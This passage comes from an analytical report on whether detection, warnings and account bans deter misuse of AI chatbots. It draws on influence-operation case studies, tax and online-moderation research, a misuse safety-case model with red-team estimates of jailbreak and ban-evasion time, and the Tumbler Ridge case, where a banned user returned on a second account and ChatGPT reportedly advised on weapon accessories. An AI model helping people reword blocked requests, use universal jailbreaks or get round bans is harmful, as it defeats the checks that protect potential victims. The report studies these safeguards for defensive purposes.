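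ChatGPT was only one of this network's tools. The scammers used it to translate and write copy, and they could replace it. They found and deceived their victims on messaging services and collected money by transfer. A messaging service can cut off their contact with victims, and the police can arrest them. For organised crime, therefore, the most valuable result of detection may be the evidence it gives to messaging services and the police. A provider that measures its success by the number of accounts it closes leaves this out.

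The "false front" cases show how much evidence an account can contain. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had acted against a Russian operation, which it named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a sham research institute in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Most of the institute's publications seem to have been genuine work by these employees, so a search for AI-written propaganda would have missed most of its output.

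The operators' own paperwork exposed the scheme. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they described impersonating a Peruvian education authority to trick schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A school held one, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the news. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught". OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point impact scale, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators took credit for events they had not caused,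 so their reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Antoniuk dates the earliest to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026, so the fake journalists had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans. One outlet has since removed their author pages, while another left the posts up. It is too early to tell whether either group will return. Catching people after 15 months is weak prevention, and advocates of detection have to count the harm done before anyone noticed.

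A smaller Russian case followed the same course. An investigation into AI-written social media posts led to a fake think tank with its own index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the think tank's website were copies of other people's work.

Evidence also helps when a group changes provider. An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 turned out to involve the same people OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published details, which suggested that the ban had displaced the group instead of stopping it.

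Blocking has limits too. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The same person kept using ChatGPT to edit status reports that described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If the refusal had scared this user away, OpenAI would have prevented no more of the campaign and learned much less about it. When groups have other tools, deterrence can move their activity to where the provider can't see it.

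### What a selection of cases can't establish

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and prefers those with a clear story. These cases include only people who were not deterred at the time, because those who gave up the idea left nothing to investigate. The cases would therefore look much the same whether fear of enforcement had deterred no one else or a great many people.

We also can't tell from the reports how often banned groups return. Of the seven case studies in the October 2025 report, only the one on Stop News is labeled "recidivist". Most of the 40-odd networks may have given up after their first ban, which would be a success for enforcement, or they may have come back with better disguises. Groups that return and get caught again are the easiest to write about, so they may make persistence look more common than it is. The cases do establish that some groups persist, and that some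 of these operate on a considerable scale.

### When the authority checks everything

A randomized tax experiment offers better evidence for catching and blocking. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

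The audits showed that cheating depended mainly on who reported the income to the tax authority. Employers report wages, and banks report interest. People evaded almost no tax on this income, but a substantial amount on income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was modest.

In the tax model described earlier, hiding a dollar of income is profitable when the tax rate t exceeds pθ, the chance of discovery times the penalty rate. When audits are occasional, p is low. When the employer has already reported the wage, p is close to 1, because a computer can compare the employer's figure with the taxpayer's on every return. A person who hid the wage would then gain almost nothing, even if the authority charged no fine and collected only the ordinary tax, so that θ = t.

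The second year of the experiment supports this reading. The earlier audits and the threat letters both led people to declare more of the income that no third party had reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties had reported, where the automatic check left little room to cheat.

AI monitoring looks more like wage matching, in which a tax agency checks returns against employers' wage reports, than like an occasional audit. A classifier can examine every request at small cost and stop an answer before the user sees it. When the block works, the user gains nothing from the request, even without a penalty. A provider that can do this for the most dangerous requests has little reason to rely on the threat of penalties.

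The comparison fails where the user's purpose matters. An employer's report is independent evidence of what the taxpayer earned, but a classifier has only the user's words. OpenAI describes a large "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or part of a crime. The provider can read all of these requests and still not know which are innocent. They resemble self-employment income, because the provider depends on users to be honest about what they are doing. A tip like WhatsApp's supplies some of the missing evidence, since it comes from someone who has seen the part of the scam that the provider can't.

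AI users also get many more attempts than taxpayers, who file one return a year, because they can keep rephrasing a blocked request. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a provider that looks at the whole account would notice 19 blocked requests in a row. Still, the calculation suggests that a good filter often delays misuse without making it impossible, so its value depends on how much delay people will put up with.

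### Discouragement by effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built around this question. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. This one concerns an AI assistant capable of helping someone cause large-scale harm, and it covers only novices (individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend).

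The model combines two curves. One gives the chance that a person succeeds after working on the project for a given time. The other gives the share of people willing to spend that long before they quit. With a attempts per year, an average damage D for each success, a chance of success p(t) for someone who invests time t, and a density f(t) describing how much time people invest, the yearly risk is

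R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. A provider can find out how much harm the assistant adds by calculating R for a world with the assistant and subtracting R for a world without it.

In the model, safeguards increase the time a person needs to finish from t to t + E, where E is the time spent getting past refusals and filters. The provider estimates E by paying a "red team" to try to defeat the safeguards and record how long each success takes.

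Bans also count as lost time. During the main test, the organisers tell testers when a ban would have happened and add hours to their score, but leave their accounts open to avoid interrupting the search for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 novices a year start a harmful project that takes 30 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an assistant that answers everything. Of the novices, 40 would give up within 5 weeks, 30 after 12 weeks, 20 after 20 weeks and 10 after 40 weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. Getting past the filters adds 6 weeks in total, and replacing banned accounts adds another 6.

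| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Expected successes | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 30 | 10 | 1 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 60 | 6 | 5 |
| Filters only | 16 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Filters and bans | 22 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With both safeguards in place, the assistant still saves a determined person eight weeks. It doesn't lead to more successes because none of these 100 people would persist for 22 weeks but give up before 30. Real people's patience would vary more gradually, so some added risk would remain.

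The people who quit in this example do so because the work takes too long, not because they fear a penalty. This is a third way for enforcement to prevent misuse, alongside deterrence and incapacitation. It can work even if users don't know the detection rate or believe that anyone is watching, but the safeguards must be as troublesome in practice as they were in the test.

Effort fits easily into the economic model. If getting past the safeguards costs a person c in time and trouble, the violation pays only when

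Y − c > pf,

where Y is the gain, p the perceived chance of being caught and f the penalty. Take the spammer from the earlier example, who stands to gain $50. Two hours of rewording prompts, at $20 an hour, would not be enough to put this person off, and neither would an expected penalty of $20. Together they come to $60, and the spammer gives up. Effort and fear can therefore each make the other more effective, and a provider that observes the drop in violations can't tell from the total which of them did the work.

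The model also shows why providers need to repair their safeguards quickly. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way of wording any request so that the AI answers as if it had no safeguards. Suppose novices in the example have one that also avoids bans. If it works for ten weeks, it removes the entire delay, and the expected number of successes goes back up to six. If the provider fixes the weakness after one week, a novice works at full speed for only that week, and the project takes 20.8 weeks instead of 22, which is still too long for all but the ten most patient novices.

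In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to make use of it. A provider that promised to respond within one month would have been fast enough. The safeguards they describe include daily updates to the model and its filters, and cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks. With these safeguards, each discovery slows misuse by everyone, including people the provider never identifies, and a count of bans misses this benefit of catching. But a month is far too long for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and the paper leaves that problem open.

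Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has measured how long novices are willing to persist, so experts would have to guess. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, which simplifies the calculation but rules out general deterrence, because nobody in the model decides against trying for fear of being caught. The model therefore can't be used to compare the effects of effort and fear, though it can show that discouragement by effort might be enough on its own.

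It also doesn't describe the groups in the threat reports. A scam compound can assign a worker to rewrite prompts all day, and a state-backed team is paid while it looks for a way around a filter. Many of their requests are in the grey zone and face no filter, so E is close to zero. Slowing people down may work well against an isolated amateur with a dangerous plan, but organised groups call for investigation and shared evidence. The case for catching and blocking needs both approaches because they work against different targets.

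### How many violators are like this

Supporters of deterrence can accept all these cases and still doubt that they are typical. OpenAI reported about 40 networks in 20 months. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in half a year, many for reasons unrelated to organised crime. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, but even 40 networks with a thousand accounts each would total only 40,000 accounts. Most violators are probably people acting alone, with one account they would prefer to keep.

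They can also cite the Danish experiment as evidence for their own side. Employees don't try to hide their wages because they know the authority already has the figures. That is deterrence with a perceived detection rate near 100%, and Kleven and colleagues explain their results with an extended version of the standard deterrence model. A chatbot user who has never heard of classifiers lacks this knowledge and will find out that a request is futile only by making it. On this reading, the Danish experiment supports thorough monitoring that users know about.

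Even the persistent groups consider risk to some extent. OpenAI reported that some workers at a scam centre in Myanmar asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud. They may have worried about prison but cared little about losing their accounts. If so, a provider can deter them only by making arrest more likely, which requires catching them and giving the authorities what it finds.

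Which approach has the larger overall effect depends partly on whether one counts violations or harm. Suppose 990 casual violators each do one unit of harm and 10 organised groups each do 200. Warnings that deter 40% of the casual violators prevent 396 units. Permanently stopping three of the groups prevents 600, although it removes only three violators out of a thousand. If each group did 100 units of harm, or if half of the harm had happened before the provider noticed, stopping three groups would prevent 300 units, and the warnings would prevent more. The published cases do not provide the figures needed to choose between these scenarios.

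## Whether warnings and visible enforcement change behaviour online

Research on social media, pornography sites and illegal online markets is more relevant to AI misuse than tax research is, because the people studied mostly acted alone, could try again within seconds, and could move to another site. Warnings and visible enforcement often reduced their rule-breaking, but many of the reductions were small or faded within weeks. The results also depend on whom the researchers reached, because people break rules for different reasons.

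### Four groups of violators

Some people break a rule without knowing it, for instance by asking a chatbot for two hundred product reviews, which the provider counts as spam. Curious users type a forbidden request to see what happens and have no plans for the answer. Motivated amateurs do want to use the answer, perhaps to get into a former partner's email, but they have little skill and usually only one account. Professionals, such as the scam centres and propaganda teams that return after a ban, break the rules as a job or a business.

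These groups probably react differently to the same warning. For people who don't know the rule, the warning is mainly information. A small risk or an extra click may be enough to deter curious users. Motivated amateurs are deterred only if they believe the provider will probably catch them, and professionals may already believe this and carry on anyway. None of the studies sorted participants into these groups, so any match between a study and a group has to be inferred from how the researchers found participants and what those participants did.

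### Warnings after a violation

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people change their behaviour when they hear that someone else has lost an account. To find accounts that Twitter was likely to suspend, the researchers collected 600,000 tweets containing hateful terms in July 2020, picked out 5,754 recently created accounts among the senders, and saved the lists of their followers. Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts within two weeks. The researchers then selected 4,327 users who followed any of 27 suspended accounts and used a hateful term in at least 3% of their tweets.

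They sent a random selection of these followers a public tweet in one of six wordings and sent the rest nothing. The tweets pointed to the suspended account and warned recipients that they could lose their own for using hateful language. Over the next week, the share of hateful tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a reduction of a tenth. The average participant posted about eight tweets a day, so this comes to less than half a hateful tweet per person over the week. After four weeks there was no clear effect.

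This is direct evidence of general deterrence, which the tax studies struggled to measure, but something other than the threat may have caused the effect. Messages that stressed what people would lose with their accounts had the smallest effect, which was not clearly different from zero. Messages designed to make the sender seem legitimate had the largest, a fall of perhaps 15–20%, although the differences between wordings were small enough to be due to chance. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the tweets may simply have made people think about their language. The senders were strangers with about 100 followers each. A warning from Twitter itself might have had a larger effect, or it might have annoyed people into posting more.

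The participants regularly used hateful language, which puts most of them closest to motivated amateurs. The researchers measured hateful language by counting words from a fixed list, so a person who switched to coded insults would appear to have improved.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a much larger study of warnings from the platform itself. It analysed 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from most readers. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. If the author already had a recent violation, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

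The researchers could not withhold moderation at random without leaving harmful comments online, so they compared comments just above a threshold with comments just below it. These comments are nearly alike, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above the line. The method is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. It is "fuzzy" because some comments below the line disappear too, for instance after a user reports them, and some above it stay up. The effect of a deletion is therefore

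change in later violations at the threshold ÷ change in the chance of deletion at the threshold.

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented an average of 0.12 later violations.

| Days after the deletion | First-time offenders: later violations | First-time offenders: comments and posts | Repeat offenders: later violations |
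|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (unclear) | −0.17 (unclear) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (unclear) | −0.28 |

The figures are changes per person over the whole period, and "unclear" marks those that chance could explain. Similar first-time offenders whose comments fell just short of deletion averaged 0.23 violations in the first week, so a deletion roughly halved violations. People whose comments were deleted also posted about a third less that week, which accounts for some of the improvement, but their posting later recovered.

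Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on violations as long-lasting. But their figures are running totals, and about 60% of the four-week reduction among first-time offenders came in the first week. The total reduction did not grow between the third week and the fourth. This pattern is uncertain because the sample shrinks as the period gets longer, but it fits an effect that fades after a few weeks at least as well as it fits a permanent one.

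Hiding comments had no measurable effect on their authors. People may never have noticed that Facebook had hidden their comments, whereas deletions came with a warning. The comparison is imperfect because hidden comments had lower scores than deleted ones. Still, it suggests that an AI provider that quietly gives weaker answers to suspicious requests shouldn't expect users to change their later behaviour.

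Deletions also improved the behaviour of other people in the same discussion. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion, later violations fell by 0.95 from an average of about 1.5, mostly among people other than the original author. These people probably committed fewer violations because they had no threatening comment to respond to. Deterrence is an unlikely explanation, since they saw no sign that Facebook had removed anything. Private conversations with a chatbot have no bystanders, so they would mostly lack this benefit.

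The first-time offenders probably included many people who did not know what Facebook prohibited, along with people who had lost their temper. The repeat offenders had already received a warning, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation for their improvement. However, the study counted only violations that Facebook later hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase a threat so that the classifier missed it would appear to have improved.

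### Warnings before the act

A warning can also appear while a person is still deciding. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) describes an experiment with a fake website that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to visit the site into three groups. Of the men sent straight to the landing page, 60% clicked to enter. The share was 43% among those who first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 38% among those who saw the same text with an animation.

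The text alone reduced attempts by more than a quarter. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that this difference was statistically significant. The further five-point reduction with the animation could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size.

An earlier trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users attempting to access “barely legal” pornography* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), used a similar fake site and 419 participants. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, the criminologists Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) report that some of the trial's warnings halved the number of visits.

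Both trials aimed to help prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material, but neither site offered any. Participants were responding to an advertised site that they could easily leave, so many of them resemble people who are merely curious. The main outcome was also a single click, and the entry figures cannot show whether a man who turned back lost interest or went to another website.

Warnings had less effect on people breaking into computers. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite experiments in which researchers put warning banners on machines they had left open to hackers. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins, though in some experiments the intruders left sooner. Critics point out that the researchers could not always distinguish human intruders from automated programs, which banners cannot deter.

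In the reThink project, two British child-protection charities and the owner of Pornhub, a legal pornography site, tried warnings on people searching for actual abuse material. From February 2021, anyone in the UK who entered certain search terms on Pornhub saw a warning and a link to an anonymous support service. In March 2022 the partners added a simple chatbot with prewritten answers. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings by August 2023.

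Over one year, 2.18 million browsing sessions included at least one warning, and almost 82% of those included only one. The evaluators describe these users as desisting. But some search terms were ambiguous, and a person who typed one by accident would look the same in the data as someone the warning had stopped. One person can also account for several sessions, because visits are linked through a file stored in the browser, and clearing that file or browsing privately starts a new session.

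A comparison of three Julys is more informative. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, 0.080% did. In July 2023 the partners switched the chatbot off, and the figure was 0.088%. The fall of about a fifth and the partial rise that followed suggest that the chatbot had some effect. But the partners had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding two months, and the evaluators had no data from before the warnings began. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that there was a "clear deterrence effect".

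The project probably reached people who had no idea what they had typed, people who were curious, and motivated amateurs. About 37% of the warned sessions began with a forbidden search, which suggests that many users came to the site for that purpose. In 5,637 sessions, people kept searching despite repeated warnings. In sessions with eight or more warnings, the share of forbidden searches was no lower in the last quarter than in the first. Very few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and the support service traced at least 68 calls and chats to the project.

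### Police advertisements and takedowns

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer parallel to worries about AI, because it gives unskilled people an ability they would otherwise lack. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Many customers wrongly believe this is legal.

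From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements warned that such attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, using decoy servers that record attack traffic. During 2017 attacks had been rising in both countries, with slopes of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States on an index that began at 100 for each. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, which is almost flat. British attacks stayed level until August and then started to grow again.

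This result has not held up well elsewhere, though it looks impressive for a campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. Moneva and Leukfeldt studied seven similar campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022 and compared attacks in each country with those in neighbours that had no campaign. Five had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it believed the police had broken its advertising rules.

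Several differences could explain why the British result did not recur. British police were also visiting potential offenders at home, which may have contributed to the British result. All the British advertisements mentioned the law, while some of the later ones appealed to social disapproval, for example by asking whether readers wanted to spoil their friends' games. The later estimates are also so imprecise that, in most comparisons, a real fall of a fifth would have been too small to distinguish from chance. The advertisements were best placed to reach curious newcomers and people who didn't know the law, since existing customers don't need to search for a booter.

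Police also shut booters down. The table lists the events that Collier and colleagues found preceded unusual drops in attacks, followed by two later operations.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a customer or associate of the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
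| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a user of the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear change | – |

The first five rows probably make enforcement look more effective than it was. The researchers began with the drops and then matched them to events, so police actions that no drop followed are missing. Overall, they found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for about four weeks, presumably in revenge, because the Dutch police had led the operation. A second study of the December 2018 seizures, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp,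 Santanna and colleagues, 2019), also found only a temporary reduction.

A takedown can reduce attacks without deterring anyone, because customers cannot buy from a site that is gone. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the buyers and sellers as well as the attacks. When police seized the 49 web addresses in December 2022, they redirected visitors to a page run by the researchers, who could then study the customers. Three quarters of about 653,000 internet addresses visited only one seized site, and fewer than 3% of visits came through services that hide a user's location. The visitors were largely unskilled and took few precautions, much like the motivated amateurs who worry AI providers.

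The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. On a hacking forum, the researchers saw more fear of arrest than five years earlier and far fewer claims that booters were legal or that police ignored them, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Perceived risk seems to have risen without a lasting fall in offences, although the people who posted about their fears may not have been the ones who kept buying attacks. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, so the operation may have caused less of a drop than the 20–40% in the table.

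The sellers are the nearest equivalent to professionals, and some of them gave up. Of the 48 booters that police seized in the first operation, 23 never came back. One operator told customers that the income was too risky, and another offered the booter's code for sale. The other 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. When police seized 11 booters the following May, including nine from the first operation, all 11 returned.

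Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, each round leaves a more determined group, and the next will appear to work less well even if police do exactly the same thing. An AI provider's bans could follow the same pattern, discouraging many people at first but few a year later.

### How to test warnings on an AI service

AI providers already warn users, but their published lists of penalties don't show how people respond. Findings about Twitter users and booter customers may not apply to chatbot users, because those groups deal with other people while a chatbot user mostly deals with a machine. A provider could run a randomised trial to measure how its own users respond to warnings.

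The provider would take users whom it has flagged for minor violations and randomly warn half of them. It would continue to refuse harmful requests from everyone, so the only thing it withholds from the other half is the notice. Suppose 20% of the unwarned users violate the policy again within three months, and the provider wants to be able to detect a fall to 18%. The number of users it needs in each group is

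n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, so if warnings do nothing, only one trial in 20 will appear to show an effect in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it will detect a real fall to 18% four times out of five. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance, and dividing by the square of the difference means that small effects take many more users to detect. To detect a fall to 19%, the provider would need almost 25,000 users per group. If warnings halved repeat violations, as deletions did in the first week on Facebook, about 200 per group would be enough. A large provider should have no trouble finding the 12,000 users needed to detect a fall to 18%.

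Measuring the outcome is harder. The provider can count how many people in each group it catches again, but this count can fall for reasons other than deterrence. In the invented example below, each group has 6,000 users, and the provider's monitoring normally catches 60% of those who violate again.

| What the warning does | Violate again on this service | Violate elsewhere instead | Share caught | Recorded violators |
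|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1,200 | 0 | 60% | 720 |
| Deters a tenth of violators | 1,080 | 0 | 60% | 648 |
| Teaches violators to hide better | 1,200 | 0 | 54% | 648 |
| Drives a tenth of violators to another service | 1,080 | 120 | 60% | 648 |

The number of recorded violators falls by 10% in all three warned groups, but total misuse falls only when the warning deters people. Users learn from a warning that a particular request triggered the monitoring, so those who want to continue have good reason to reword it. The Facebook study cannot distinguish deterrence from evasion because its researchers had to rely on the platform's own later enforcement.

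To rule out the possibility that warned users are only hiding violations better, the provider should randomly sample conversations from both groups, whether or not its classifiers flagged them, and give them to reviewers who don't know which users were warned. Random sampling can include violations that the classifiers miss, and blind review keeps reviewers from reading warned users' messages with more suspicion or sympathy. Reviewers who read every conversation and made no mistakes would find 1,200 violators in the warned group if the warning had only taught users to hide, and 1,080 if it had deterred some of them.

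In practice, reviewers would read only a sample of each user's conversations. If a repeat violator breaks the rules in one conversation out of 15, ten randomly chosen conversations will include at least one violation about half the time. The reviewers would then find violations by 10% of unwarned users and 9% of warned ones, instead of 20% and 18%. To detect that smaller difference, the provider would need about 13,500 users per group, and the reviewers would have to read about 270,000 conversations. They would still miss some violations in the conversations they read, since a well-disguised request for help with a scam can look like ordinary business writing.

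Blind review can't show what people do after they leave the service, so the provider has to keep everyone in the analysis, look for new accounts that belong to the same people, and compare how many users in each group leave. Suppose reviewers find 18% of the warned users violating again, against 20% of the others, but an extra 3% of the warned users have left. If all of those people carry on violating elsewhere, the true figure for the warned group is 21%, and the warning has prevented nothing overall. If they have all stopped, the reduction is real. The trial can establish this range, but narrowing it would require information from other services.

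A third group could help show why a warning works. It would receive a friendly explanation of the rule with no mention of monitoring or penalties, similar to the Norwegian tax letter that asked people to recheck their deductions. If the explanation reduced violations as much as the warning did, the warning's benefit would come mostly from learning the rule rather than from fear. The provider should also measure the outcome at several points, such as after one week, one month and six months, because the effect on Twitter had disappeared within a month.

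Even a large trial would show little about professionals. If they made up 1% of the 12,000 users, each group would contain about 60 of them. If 80% of the unwarned professionals violated the policy again, the trial could reliably detect a change only if warnings reduced that figure to about 57% or lower. A responsible provider also wouldn't leave a known scam network running for three months to see how it reacts to a warning.

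## Whether losing an account is a real penalty

The spammer in the earlier example expected to lose $200 along with the account. The calculation depended on that figure, because the threat of a ban deters only people who value what they would lose. If someone can replace an account in a few minutes, even certain detection is a weak deterrent.

### What a banned user loses

A banned user who pays for a subscription loses the rest of the current period, unless the provider refunds it. *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), from the German IT firm ctsd, puts the ChatGPT Plus plan at about $20 a month, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists larger plans at $100, $200 and $500. On a monthly plan, the user can lose at most one month's fee. They lose no money on later months, because they stop paying for them.

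The work saved in an account may be worth more to a user than the subscription. In early November 2026, many people reported that OpenAI had suddenly closed their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the Chinese technology site 机器之心 covered them, and the reports remained unverified. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the main problem for these users was losing their prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients. Some also lost the "memories" ChatGPT had stored about them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). A ban does not have to destroy this material, though. One blocked Claude user said he could still export his chats, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Allowing exports is fairer to people banned by mistake, but it makes a ban less of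 a threat.

After a ban, a person who still wants an AI model can open a new account with the same provider or switch to another model. A sensible person picks whichever is cheaper. The total loss is therefore

f = S + H + min(R, Q) + qL,

where S is the unused subscription, H the lost history, R the cost of returning, and Q the cost of making do with the next-best model. The last term covers the police and the courts: q is the chance that a ban leads to legal trouble, and L is what that trouble would cost.

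The table gives invented figures for three users who face no legal risk.

| User | Unused subscription | Lost history | Cost of switching | Total loss if returning costs $5 | Total loss if returning costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user with a free account | $0 | $5 | $20 | $10 | $25 |
| Freelancer halfway through a month on a $200 plan | $100 | $500 | $300 | $605 | $800 |
| Spammer with a cheap plan | $10 | $0 | $60 | $15 | $70 |

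The spammer would gain $50 from a campaign. If returning costs $5, a ban costs $15, so the campaign is still profitable even if the provider catches every spammer after the fact. If returning costs $200, the spammer switches to another model instead, and the ban costs only $70. The perceived detection rate would then have to exceed 71% (50 ÷ 70) to deter the campaign. If there were no other model to use, a ban would cost $210 and a rate of 24% would be enough.

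In both scenarios, the freelancer has by far the most to lose. Bans threaten people who have built their work around an account much more than people who treat accounts as disposable, and the first group probably contains far more legitimate users. Google can restrict a whole Google account, which would hurt almost anyone who uses it in daily life but not someone who created it only to run a scam.

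### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant from the town's secondary school (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT about eight months before the attack.

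Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning of violence.

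OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the police had published her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) also reported. OpenAI then gave the account to investigators.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its test for referrals. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing "several months ago", and no longer expected a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. The letter is dated 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of this work came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the newer rules. After meeting Canadian ministers, she also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, a better search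 for returning violators that puts the most dangerous first, and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger the automated system.

The case shows that a provider can detect a violator, review and ban the account, and still fail to keep the person off its service. It also suggests that OpenAI's system lacked some information about identity, since a name was enough to find the second account. Having two accounts is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI explains on its help pages how to switch between several, so the system has to distinguish returning violators from the many people who have, for example, a work account and a private one.

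O'Leary's letter doesn't include the date the attacker opened the second account. If she already had it in June 2025, OpenAI failed to connect two existing accounts, and a barrier against new ones would not have helped. It is also unknown what the police would have done with a referral, or whether they could have prevented the attack. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a media report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If those conversations continued after June 2025, the ban was a very small penalty.

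One case also can't show how often bans fail. People learned about this second account because its owner committed a mass killing. Nobody hears about banned users who give up, or who return and do no harm. And the case is weak evidence about deterrence in general, because someone prepared to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison, let alone losing access to a chatbot.

More facts may come out in court. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September 2026, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order. Victims and their families have sued the company. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). These actions put pressure on the provider but don't raise the penalty for users. They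 could still affect users indirectly, because a company that expects to be held liable for failing to report cases has a reason to report more of them.

### Raising the cost of return

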